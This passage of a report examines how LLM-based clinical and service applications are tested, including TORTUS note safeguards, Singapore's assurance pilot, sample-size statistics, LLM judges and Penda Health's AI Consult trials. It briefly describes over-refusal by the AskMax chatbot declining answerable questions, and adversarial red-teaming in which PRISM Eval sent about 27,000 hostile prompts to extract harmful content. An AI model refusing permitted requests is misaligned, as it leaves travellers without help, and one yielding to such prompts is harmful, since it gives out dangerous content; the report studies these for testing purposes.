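To test these safeguards, the company needed to measure how often notes strayed from the stated purpose. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), in a chapter written by TORTUS, describes the method. Software split each note into small pieces and picked out those without support in the consultation. A second LLM then answered three yes-or-no questions about each unsupported piece: could it change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect some other clinical decision? Using one language model to grade another system's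 output is known as LLM as judge. A single "yes" marked the whole note as out of scope.

One flagged sentence stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could lead a doctor to misdiagnose a lung disease. Another recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, but nobody had given that advice.

"Out of scope" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it seems to. A flagged note contained at least one unsupported statement that might sway a decision, but it did not necessarily offer a diagnosis. The measure also does not cover missing information, which is one of the Royal College of Physicians' main worries. TORTUS considered studying omissions but left them out to keep the analysis manageable.

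**The offline test** used 100 simulated consultations. The testers added text to the context box every time, including requests for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. **The live test** was a shadow run on 580 real consultations, in which the system produced notes with each safeguard on or off. These were the shares of notes marked as out of scope:

| Safeguards switched on | Offline | Live |
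|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

Both safeguards helped offline. In live use, the Shell still had a strong effect, but the Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect because clinicians typed something into the context box in only about 15 percent of consultations, so most of the time it had nothing to inspect. TORTUS also found little sign that the clinicians who did type were trying to manipulate the system.

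Out-of-scope notes fell from 39 to 20 percent "with guardrails active", as MHRA puts it, where "guardrails" covers both the Shell and the Context Guardrail. The Shell can account for the entire fall, since the figure was 17 percent with the Shell alone and the Context Guardrail had no measurable effect. TORTUS's *Clinical AI, grounded in science* also credits the Shell with the improvement in both settings.

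The live figure of 30 percent, which suggests that the Context Guardrail helped when it worked alone, is probably a misprint. The case study gives a standard deviation of 0.49 beside it, which for a yes-or-no measure corresponds to a share of about 40 percent (at 30 percent it would be 0.46). The average share of flagged pieces per note, which the significance test used, also barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.8 percent. The gap between 17 and 20 percent doesn't show that the guardrail did harm, since the same average was 1.1 percent in one case and 1.2 percent in the other.

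A hospital could still sensibly keep the Context Guardrail for rare manipulation attempts, but it should not expect the guardrail to improve ordinary notes, even though the offline results might suggest that it would. The offline test measured whether the guardrail could resist manipulation, while the live test mostly showed how rarely anyone attempts it. Even if none of the 87 live consultations with typed context included an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent of such consultations, by the rule of three.

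The case also shows that high accuracy does not guarantee fitness for use. With both safeguards on, 98.9 percent of the pieces in live notes had support in the source material, yet one note in five was out of scope. Small error rates add up over a document. If a note has 20 pieces and each has an independent 1.1 percent chance of being unsupported, about 20 percent of notes will contain at least one unsupported piece. A clinician who signs whole notes will care more about the rate per note than the rate per piece.

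The Shell's success calls for some caution because TORTUS sells the product, designed the measure and ran the test. The Shell deletes unsupported text and the measure counts unsupported text, so the test would miss any kind of error that both overlook. To protect privacy, nobody stored or saw the clinical data in the live test, so clinicians could not check the judge's verdicts against the notes. The effect was large in both settings, which makes its direction convincing, but its exact size is less convincing.

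TORTUS says it moved from Class I to Class IIa in June 2026. Under guidance the MHRA published the following month, a product that did only what the original purpose statement described would probably not have been a medical device. Without safeguards, 39 percent of its notes contained unsupported content that might affect care, but that alone would not have changed the product's legal status.

### Numan: harmless features in combination

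TORTUS could move outside its intended purpose by accident, whereas Numan, a digital healthcare company, was worried about doing so gradually, through steps that were each reasonable. Numan's app has an AI coach called Nu, which helps people on a weight-loss programme with diet, exercise and habits. Some of them take anti-obesity medication. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, not a medical device.

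For the workshop on 5 February 2026, the company described four versions of Nu:

1. The first gives general lifestyle advice and uses no clinical or structured personal data.
2. The second adapts its advice to data such as sleep, activity and weight.
3. The third also uses blood test results that a clinician has reviewed.
4. The fourth combines clinical data with a memory of earlier conversations and tailors its replies over time.

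Participants were comfortable with general advice and did not think personalisation alone was decisive. They were much less comfortable when Nu explained a blood result to a particular person. Much of the discussion was about iron. Telling someone their iron is low sounds like information, while telling them they have iron deficiency sounds like a diagnosis. Suggesting supplements makes even the first statement more medical. If Nu also stores the result and compares it with the next one, it starts to resemble a monitoring device.

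A company could add a memory to its product in spring and blood results in autumn, approve each as a minor change, and end up with a medical device without having decided to build one. MHRA therefore advises manufacturers to periodically review the whole product, not only each addition. The surrounding service matters too. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants saw advice to walk 10,000 steps as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could become medical advice for patients on obesity medication.

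The participants' reasoning changed during the day. They gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in general. Once they had a specific product in front of them, they judged it mostly by what it did and how people would use it, and they thought disclaimers were not enough. This is a good argument for showing regulators sample outputs, and it fits poorly with guidance that can treat two identical products differently because of an advertising claim.

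The exercise could not establish how Nu would perform, because a planned live demonstration failed for technical reasons and nobody tested the prototype's answers for correctness. The group also did not find a precise point at which Nu would become a device. A patient representative argued strongly for the benefits of richer personal context. Others pointed out that some illnesses change what counts as a normal blood result, so a coach without information about the illness could give confident but misleading advice. Only a test with real or realistic patient histories could show how often that would happen.

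### Compared with what?

"Adequate" performance can be judged against a perfect system or against the person who does the job now. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians replied that they could not guarantee 99 percent accuracy in their own transcription. Under the stricter standard, a hospital might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors do, which would leave patients worse off.

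The human standard is usually the better one for deciding whether to adopt a system, but someone has to measure it. The TORTUS test did not include notes that clinicians wrote unaided, so it cannot show whether 20 percent is better or worse than normal practice. Applying the same measure to unaided notes would not be a fair comparison, because doctors write down things they saw or concluded but never said aloud, and a check against the transcript would count these as unsupported.

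Human judgement can also be the wrong standard when the system may be better than the humans. Octopath counts dividing cells in tissue images, and MHRA notes that workshop participants heard it had detected 32 percent more of them than pathologists. If the pathologists' count is treated as correct, every extra cell is a mistake, but molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of the extra cells really were dividing. PANProfiler, which predicts the result of a laboratory test for bowel cancer from an ordinary image, was compared with a more independent standard, the laboratory test itself. On 791 cases, it identified 97.86 percent of the positives that the laboratory had found. Its developer also proposed reporting how often the software gives a definite answer, the kind of figure that would have drawn attention to the photographs Google's system rejected.

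A fair count of errors is still incomplete because errors differ in severity. Suppose doctors make ten mistakes in 100 notes, one of them serious, while a system makes five, two of them serious. The system is more accurate but arguably less fit for use. Members of the expert committee therefore wanted to combine frequency with severity, although clinicians warned that they can often judge severity only afterwards. A hospital can still decide before the trial to count certain errors separately, such as an invented allergy or a wrong dose, and give them their own limit.

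Another reason to require more than "no worse than a doctor" is that a fault in a widely used note-taker can affect every clinic that has it, and so reach many more patients than one doctor's bad habit. The hospital should also compare doctors working alone with doctors using the system, since doctors will catch some of its errors, though perhaps fewer as they come to trust it.

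## Reliability and how it is tested

A hospital that sets a limit on invented allergies or wrong doses then has to find out whether the system stays within it. Reliability is how often, and how badly, an application fails on the cases it will handle, and it depends heavily on the mix of those cases. A note-taker that fails in one consultation in 1,000 nationally may fail in one in ten when the patient speaks through an interpreter, which would make it unreliable for a clinic with many such patients.

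*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that expected failures equal the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. Over Scout's 80,465 tasks at Duke, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 80 failures, and a rate of 1 percent would mean about 800. A small test can easily miss that difference, because one failure in 300 test cases is plausible at either rate.

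### Singapore's assurance pilot

The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how organisations test real applications. It began with 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Testing took place in March and April (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*), and a continuing sandbox followed in July (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026).

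The AI Verify Foundation lists five ground rules:

1. The application uses at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video).
2. It is live or intended to go live, which rules out proofs of concept.
3. The exercise consists of technical testing, as opposed to checks on whether the organisation followed its procedures.
4. The firm tests the application and not just the underlying model.
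5. The tester is a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Testing the whole application matters because each added part can fail. Changi Airport's chatbot, for example, filters the question, looks up airport information, writes a reply and then checks it. A good model will still give a wrong answer if the lookup returns the wrong page. An outside tester avoids the conflict of interest in the TORTUS test.

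The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot shows how the firms tested but gives little evidence of how well the 17 applications performed. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, but the firms did not test on live production data. Each exercise therefore resembled the first stage of a sector pilot, although the application had often moved past that stage.

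Each deployer and its tester made four choices: which risk to test, which metric would measure it, what test data to use, and which evaluator would mark the outputs. An evaluator can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Three of the cases show how much the choices varied:

| Application | Risk | Metric | Test data | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's report summariser | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Matches with specialists' answers | About 100 past reports | Rules written in Python |
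| Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax | Invented answers, toxic language, wrongful refusal | Rate of each failure | About 100 simulated conversations per topic | Three automated judges, with human checks |
| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant, FinMate | Misstated facts, misuse by staff | Share of stated facts that are right, and share of required facts present | 400 artificial case narratives and 300 artificial queries | An LLM to extract facts and rules to compare them |

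The AI Verify Foundation reports that inaccuracy, including incomplete and unstable answers, was a concern for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were the next most common concerns, at nine applications each. Local circumstances shaped these concerns. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, worried about unfair bias because many countries' recruitment laws address it. Fourtitude, which was testing a customer service chatbot for Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

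Choosing a metric was difficult because two firms can use the same word for different things. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in the output, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a summary describes a patient as a non-smoker and the records never mention smoking, the summary is faithful only in the second sense.

The most common difficulty was finding or generating suitable test cases, which 13 of the 17 participants struggled to do. Even Changi General Hospital, which had patients' old reports, needed specialists to relabel them. Deciding what to test also took much of the time, so most firms ran only a few hundred cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many deployers and testers needed 50 to 100 hours of work between them, spread over two to four weeks.

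Of the pilot's 17 evaluations, 13 or 14 used human reviewers and 13 or 14 used LLM judges (the pilot's report gives both figures in each case). Three participants had trouble repeating their results because the same application gave different answers to the same input. When answers vary like this, one correct answer is weak evidence that the application will answer the same question correctly next time.

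### Three checks on one summary

Before the pilot, Changi General Hospital scored its summaries with an off-the-shelf measure of summary quality, but it was not sure that the score tracked expert judgement. SoftServe helped it to break the problem into three checks:

1. **Final recommendation.** Does the application's follow-up advice match the specialist's?
2. **Extracted facts.** Do the eight facts it took from the reports match the specialist's?
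3. **Implied recommendation.** SoftServe wrote the US guideline's decision tree as Python code. When the code receives the facts that the application extracted, does it reach the same advice as the application?

Suppose, to simplify, that the guideline calls patients back after three years if they had at least three polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and after seven years otherwise. Here are three invented patients, each with four polyps:

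| Patient's largest polyp | What the application reads and advises | Final recommendation | Extracted facts | Implied recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 12 mm | Two polyps, 12 mm: three years | Right | Wrong | Agrees |
| Ben, 5 mm | Two polyps, 5 mm: seven years | Wrong | Wrong | Agrees |
| Carl, 5 mm | Four polyps, 5 mm: seven years | Wrong | Right | Disagrees |

If the hospital checked only the final recommendation, Ana's summary would pass. The application made the same miscount for Ana and Ben. Ana's advice is still correct because of the size of her largest polyp, but Ben is told to return four years late. Carl receives the same wrong advice as Ben for a different reason. The application misread Ben's report, but it read Carl's correctly and then misapplied the guideline. The hospital would need to fix a different part of the system in each case.

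These checks are easy to repeat and don't rely on another language model to judge the answers. However, according to the AI Verify Foundation, SoftServe found unusual cases that its code did not cover. Nobody ran the planned check on whether the specialists' answers were consistent with one another during the pilot. The work also suggested an improvement to the application, since extracting the facts one at a time appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once.

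An average score would hide most of this. A standard measure of summary quality may weight every claim equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. Suppose the hospital checks eight facts in each of 100 reports, and the application miscounts the polyps in ten reports but gets everything else right. It scores 98.75 percent (790 of 800 facts correct), yet up to ten patients may be on the wrong schedule. An application that made ten mistakes in some harmless detail would get the same score.

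### When refusing is a failure

SoftServe wanted the application at Changi General Hospital to pass doubtful cases to a person, but the same caution could count as a failure at Changi Airport. The airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about matters such as check-in, transit and shops, partly to relieve frontline staff, and a needless refusal may send the traveller back to them. A chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect score if the airport had measured only invented answers and toxic language.

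In AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the airport and one of its testers, Guardrails AI, counted it as over-refusal when AskMax declined a question that its knowledge base could answer. Their metric was the share of refusals that were wrong, which can favour a chatbot that wrongly refuses more questions. A chatbot that refuses two questions, one of them wrongly, scores 50 percent, while one that refuses 100 questions, 40 of them wrongly, scores 40 percent, which looks better. The share of answerable questions that the chatbot refuses would be a fairer measure of what travellers experience.

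Guardrails AI generated about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic and ran them against a copy of the chatbot. The participants changed their priorities partway through, after they saw recurring patterns. This is sensible when the aim is to find faults, but it makes the failure rates harder to interpret, because the participants had already seen some of the results when they decided what to focus on.

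The other tester, PRISM Eval, sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts covering six kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation and hate. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information, and any score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get a harmful reply, but nobody could say whether that number was good enough, because no accepted threshold exists for public chatbots. The test also does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because PRISM Eval's software kept refining its prompts in response to AskMax's replies, which very few travellers do.

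The same replies can produce different failure rates depending on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* therefore calculates failure rates in three ways. The strictest definition counts only harmful replies to dangerous requests, a broader one adds other replies that fail to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A deployer that picks its definition after seeing the replies can make its application look better or worse.

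### How many cases are enough

Suppose an application fails at a rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives the following figures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 tests show a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Tests needed for a 99.99% chance |
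|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

In a guest column in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time with 99.99 percent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63 percent.

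The error may come from the fact that a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces an average of one failure in 10,000 tests, though there is still a 37 percent chance of seeing none. It may also come from a misplaced decimal point, because 10,000 tests would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1 percent. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) repeats the mistaken figure in a footnote. Mohiuddin used the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument.

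The rule of three comes from the same formula. If 300 tests find no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equals 0.05. That value is 0.99 percent, and dividing three by 300 gives almost the same answer. At any higher failure rate, 300 tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. So a firm with this result could not rule out a failure in about one use in 100. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

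How reliable a system must be depends on the job. An airport might tolerate one wrong answer in 100 about where to buy a SIM card. For Changi General Hospital's polyp count, 100 reports without an error would still have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that reads financial documents, and calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1 percent takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

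An organisation needs more clean reports if it sets a limit on several facts and wants to be confident about all of them together, because each fact is another chance to be wrong. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5 percent risk of error equally among the facts. With eight facts, each gets 0.625 percent, and the number of clean reports needed rises to about 5,070.

Small tests are still useful for finding common faults. If an application fails on 5 percent of cases, 50 tests have a 92 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. Testers can also focus on inputs that are likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that LLM failures cluster on particular kinds of input. Its method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests more of them, and then corrects the result for this oversampling. In the most striking example, which used one question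 template and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this cut the number of tests by a factor of 156. The method needs a defined set of possible inputs to sample from, which is much easier to specify for a question template than for a hospital's reports.

### Why synthetic cases weaken the result

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that they come from the same mix of cases as real use. Synthetic cases can violate both assumptions.

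Tookitaki's FinMate drafts narratives for bank staff who investigate alerts about possible money laundering. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) explains that the testing firm Resaro had no production data from Tookitaki's clients, so it created artificial cases. Of the 400 narrative samples, 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 contained deliberate errors such as misspelt names or negative ages. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but such errors probably appear in fewer than a quarter of a bank's real alerts, so the overall failure rate on these samples does not predict the rate at any particular bank.

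If the bank knows its own mix of cases, it can partly correct for this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends comparing how often each class of case appears in the tests with how often it is expected to appear in operation, and reweighting the results to match. Reweighting can show that a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 300 clean tests include only 30 in Mandarin, but 40 percent of the bank's alerts are in Mandarin. With only 30 clean tests, the failure rate in Mandarin could still be as high as 9.5 percent. Even if the application never failed in English, it could then fail on 3.8 percent of all alerts, almost four times the limit the formula gives for 300 tests.

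Reweighting test cases can't correct for a kind of case that nobody thought to generate. Real records contain oddities such as abbreviations that only one team uses, or a customer whose two surnames appear in different orders on different forms. People who invent test cases are likely to leave out the oddities they don't know about, and an LLM that generates cases from the official documents may leave them out too.

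The other difficulty is that the tests may not be independent. To test whether FinMate would refuse improper requests, Resaro manually collected queries that broke anti-money-laundering policies and then created random variations of them. If a tester made ten variations of each of 30 requests, and FinMate treated all ten versions of a request alike, the 300 tests would provide only as much information as 30. If FinMate passed them all, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent, rather than at most about 1 percent if the tests were independent.

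Synthetic cases are well suited to finding faults and checking repairs. The testers know the right answer because they wrote the facts themselves, they put no customer's data at risk, and they can include a rare danger as often as they like. But a deployer that wants to know how often the application will fail needs a random sample of its own cases, even if that sample is small.

### Language models as judges

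Physicians or other people, LLM judges, or fixed rules can mark these outputs. *Artificial Authority* reports a comparison in which an LLM judge took 22 seconds to assess a clinical summary and physicians took about ten minutes. At those rates, marking 3,000 summaries would take physicians 500 hours and the judge about 18. Fixed rules are faster still, but they can't easily detect a tactless reply or an important omission from a summary.

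A judge can accept a bad output or reject a good one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how these mistakes distort a score. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers but also 30 percent of incorrect ones. If the application is right half the time, the judge accepts 45 percent of all answers correctly and another 15 percent by mistake, giving a score of 60 percent. If the application is right 90 percent of the time, its score is only 84 percent, so the judge's mistakes can raise the score of a poor application and lower that of a good one.

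Rare failures are especially hard to measure with an imperfect judge. Suppose a judge catches 70 percent of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones. If 1,000 outputs include ten bad ones, it would reject seven of those and 99 of the 990 good ones, so the failure rate would appear to be 10.6 percent when it is really 1 percent. Staff could recheck the 106 rejected outputs, but they would still miss the three bad ones that the judge accepted. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a test that finds none. If the judge misses 30 percent of failures and 300 outputs produce no confirmed failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1.4 percent, compared with 1 percent if the judge made no mistakes.

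The evidence on the reliability of LLM judges is mixed. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared LLM judges with clinicians who had scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge that sorted real exchanges between patients and an AI system into four categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time, and its kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was also high, at 0.852 out of 1. Raw agreement alone can mislead, because a judge that accepts every answer will be right 95 percent of the time if 95 percent of the answers are fine.

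Agreement can be much higher on one quality than on another. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* had an LLM judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee mark answers to questions about eye problems. On accuracy, the judge's kappa with the senior doctor was 0.788, higher than the trainee's 0.664. On completeness, the judge's kappa was only 0.436, lower than the trainee's 0.572. This gap is worrying for anyone testing summaries, because a missing fact can do as much harm as a false one.

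The most sceptical evidence comes from Essen University Hospital in Germany. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six LLM judges on German clinical texts that experts had already assessed. They then asked what would have changed if a well-performing judge had replaced the experts:

- When the task was to rate a text, 57.2 percent of the ratings changed.
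- When the task was to pick the better of two discharge summaries, 41.7 percent of the winners changed.
- When the task was to find errors in letters to patients, the judge missed about 10 percent of the major and critical ones.

The miss rate of 10 percent came from the combination of judge and prompt that found the most errors, which also raised many false alarms. Other combinations found as few as 13 percent of the errors. In the comparisons of discharge summaries, swapping the order of the two texts reversed between 17 and 34 percent of a judge's choices. Every judge also favoured text written by a model. Experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6 percent of the time, but the judge that replaced them did so only 66.3 percent of the time. A hospital that used this judge to decide whether AI summaries were as good as its doctors' would get a result biased towards the AI.

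Pakull and colleagues tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, on texts from a single hospital, so stronger commercial models might do better. The favourable studies also used well-defined tasks with explicit criteria. Still, several of the Essen judges agreed well with the experts on pooled measures, so the results cannot be dismissed as the product of unusually bad judges. The problems appeared when the researchers looked at individual criteria and decisions. A hospital should ask for the miss rate on the errors it fears most, since a high average agreement can hide a high miss rate.

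### Calibrating a judge

Experts calibrate a judge by marking some of the same outputs and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI tuned its three judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its reviewers also checked a sample of results from every topic. A tester should keep the outputs used for tuning separate from those used for the final comparison, because a judge tuned on one set of examples will look better on that set than on new ones.

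In Essen, adding detailed rules to the judge's prompt often moved every model's ratings further from the experts' ratings. Showing the models worked examples of expert judgements helped with most ratings, but no prompting method improved any model on all three tasks.

Once the testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct its score:

true score = (share accepted + share of bad outputs rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good outputs accepted + share of bad outputs rejected − 1)

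For the judge in Lee and colleagues' example, an apparent score of 84 percent gives a corrected score of (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 90 percent. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. In another example with this judge, Lee and colleagues found that narrowing the uncertainty in the corrected score to 10 percentage points takes about 200 expert-marked outputs, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs. That precision might be enough to tell a poor application from a good one, but it could not show that the failure rate was below 1 percent.

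Those 200 outputs also need to include plenty of bad ones, or the experts will learn little about what the judge misses. If an application fails 1 percent of the time, a random sample of 200 outputs would contain about two failures. Testers can collect known failures from earlier versions or plant errors, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Calibration can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates change. The denominator of the correction formula is small when the judge is weak, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. If the denominator is 0.6, a three-point error in the numerator becomes a five-point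 error in the corrected score. If it is 0.1, the same error becomes 30 points.

In Fiedler's test on biology questions, this value for one judge was 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Calibrating the judge once and using the result for both models could lead evaluators to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. The problem was smaller on the mathematics questions. A hospital that changes the model behind its summariser should therefore have experts mark some of the new summaries before it uses an old calibration to judge whether the change was an improvement.

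## Measuring benefit against a comparison group

A summariser can pass all of these tests and still do no good. The doctors might have noticed the same facts without it. They might ignore its correct advice, or take as long to check its summaries as they used to take to read the reports. Many patients will recover or not regardless of what the summary contains. Reliability tests compare the system's output with the right answer, so they don't measure benefit, which is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it.

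Nobody can observe the same visit both with and without the system, so organisers use a comparison group of similar people who work or receive care without it over the same period. Comparing results before and after the system is introduced is easier but much weaker. If a clinic switches on a new tool just as the flu season ends, its patients will do better whether or not the tool helps. Stanford's pilot of discharge summaries had this weakness.

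Organisers also have to choose what to compare. A process measure records how staff did the work, such as whether a doctor ordered the right test. An outcome measure records what happened to the people served, such as whether the patient got better. Process measures are popular because every visit provides some evidence about process, while few end in serious harm. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI and found that most measured an intermediate result, such as whether doctors spotted a polyp. None had deaths as its main outcome. Topol also reported the first trial that did, in which AI alerts about heart recordings cut deaths within 90 days by 17 percent among nearly 16,000 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan.

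AI advice to doctors can save lives, but improving the process of care doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. Two large studies of one tool, AI Consult, show how much process and outcome results can differ.

### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship, and often has no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can still reject its advice. Penda's earlier version worked only when officers asked for help, and they used it in about 60 percent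 of visits.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Penda can't learn from one convincing case how often this happens, or how often an alert sends a family to a specialist unnecessarily.

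Both studies compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't, and the organisers chose at random who got it. A patient's group therefore depended on which officer they saw. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the keenest officers all end up with the tool. The organisers could have randomised patients instead, but then the same officer would have had AI Consult for some patients and not others, and would have applied what they learned from it to patients in the comparison group.

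Officers seem to learn from AI Consult. In the first study, the share of visits where the tool's first verdict was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who saw the alerts. The share stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the others, for whom Penda ran the tool without showing alerts, as in a shadow run.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although the two groups in the results add up to 39,579. The error figures come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from these visits on five-point scales, without knowing which officers had the tool, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

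From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than officers without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without it and 49 percent with it.

The groups differed in more than their access to the tool. During the first month, officers had training but no further push to use AI Consult, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could easily have been chance. Penda saw that officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so it appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual officers and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent.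 The later, larger reductions in error therefore reflect both AI Consult and the management campaign, and a clinic that buys only the software shouldn't expect them.

The physicians also judged the officers' notes rather than the consultations themselves. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study, notes by officers using it had a median of 600 characters, against 490 in the comparison group. If an officer always asks about allergies but starts recording the answer only when the tool prompts for it, the score for history-taking rises without any change in the patient's care. Fuller notes can't account for all of the improvement, since the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines, but they may explain why history-taking scores improved most.

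Korom and colleagues had two of OpenAI's other models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the notes as well:

| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | According to GPT-4.1 | According to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' ratings mostly showed larger gains than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be due to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people work towards it. The officers had spent weeks adjusting their notes until one OpenAI model approved them, and two other OpenAI models then graded the results.

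A more flattering explanation is that random disagreement among the physicians made a real difference between the groups look smaller. They often disagreed about whether a note contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), and the models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed among themselves. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, and until someone does, the physicians' lower figures are safer to plan with.

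Penda also telephoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients have no outcome data. Outcomes can also be misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted. If Penda had counted patients who went elsewhere as failures, inappropriate prescribing would have looked better than appropriate prescribing.

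### No clear change in treatment failure

The randomised trial that followed used an outcome as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 52 of the officers to use AI Consult. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only 90 of them.

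In the trial, a treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event.

The tool again did well on measures of process. Reviewers read the notes of 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also no clear change in several specific tasks that officers with the tool should have done better, such as prescribing the right antibiotic or starting treatment for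 high blood pressure.

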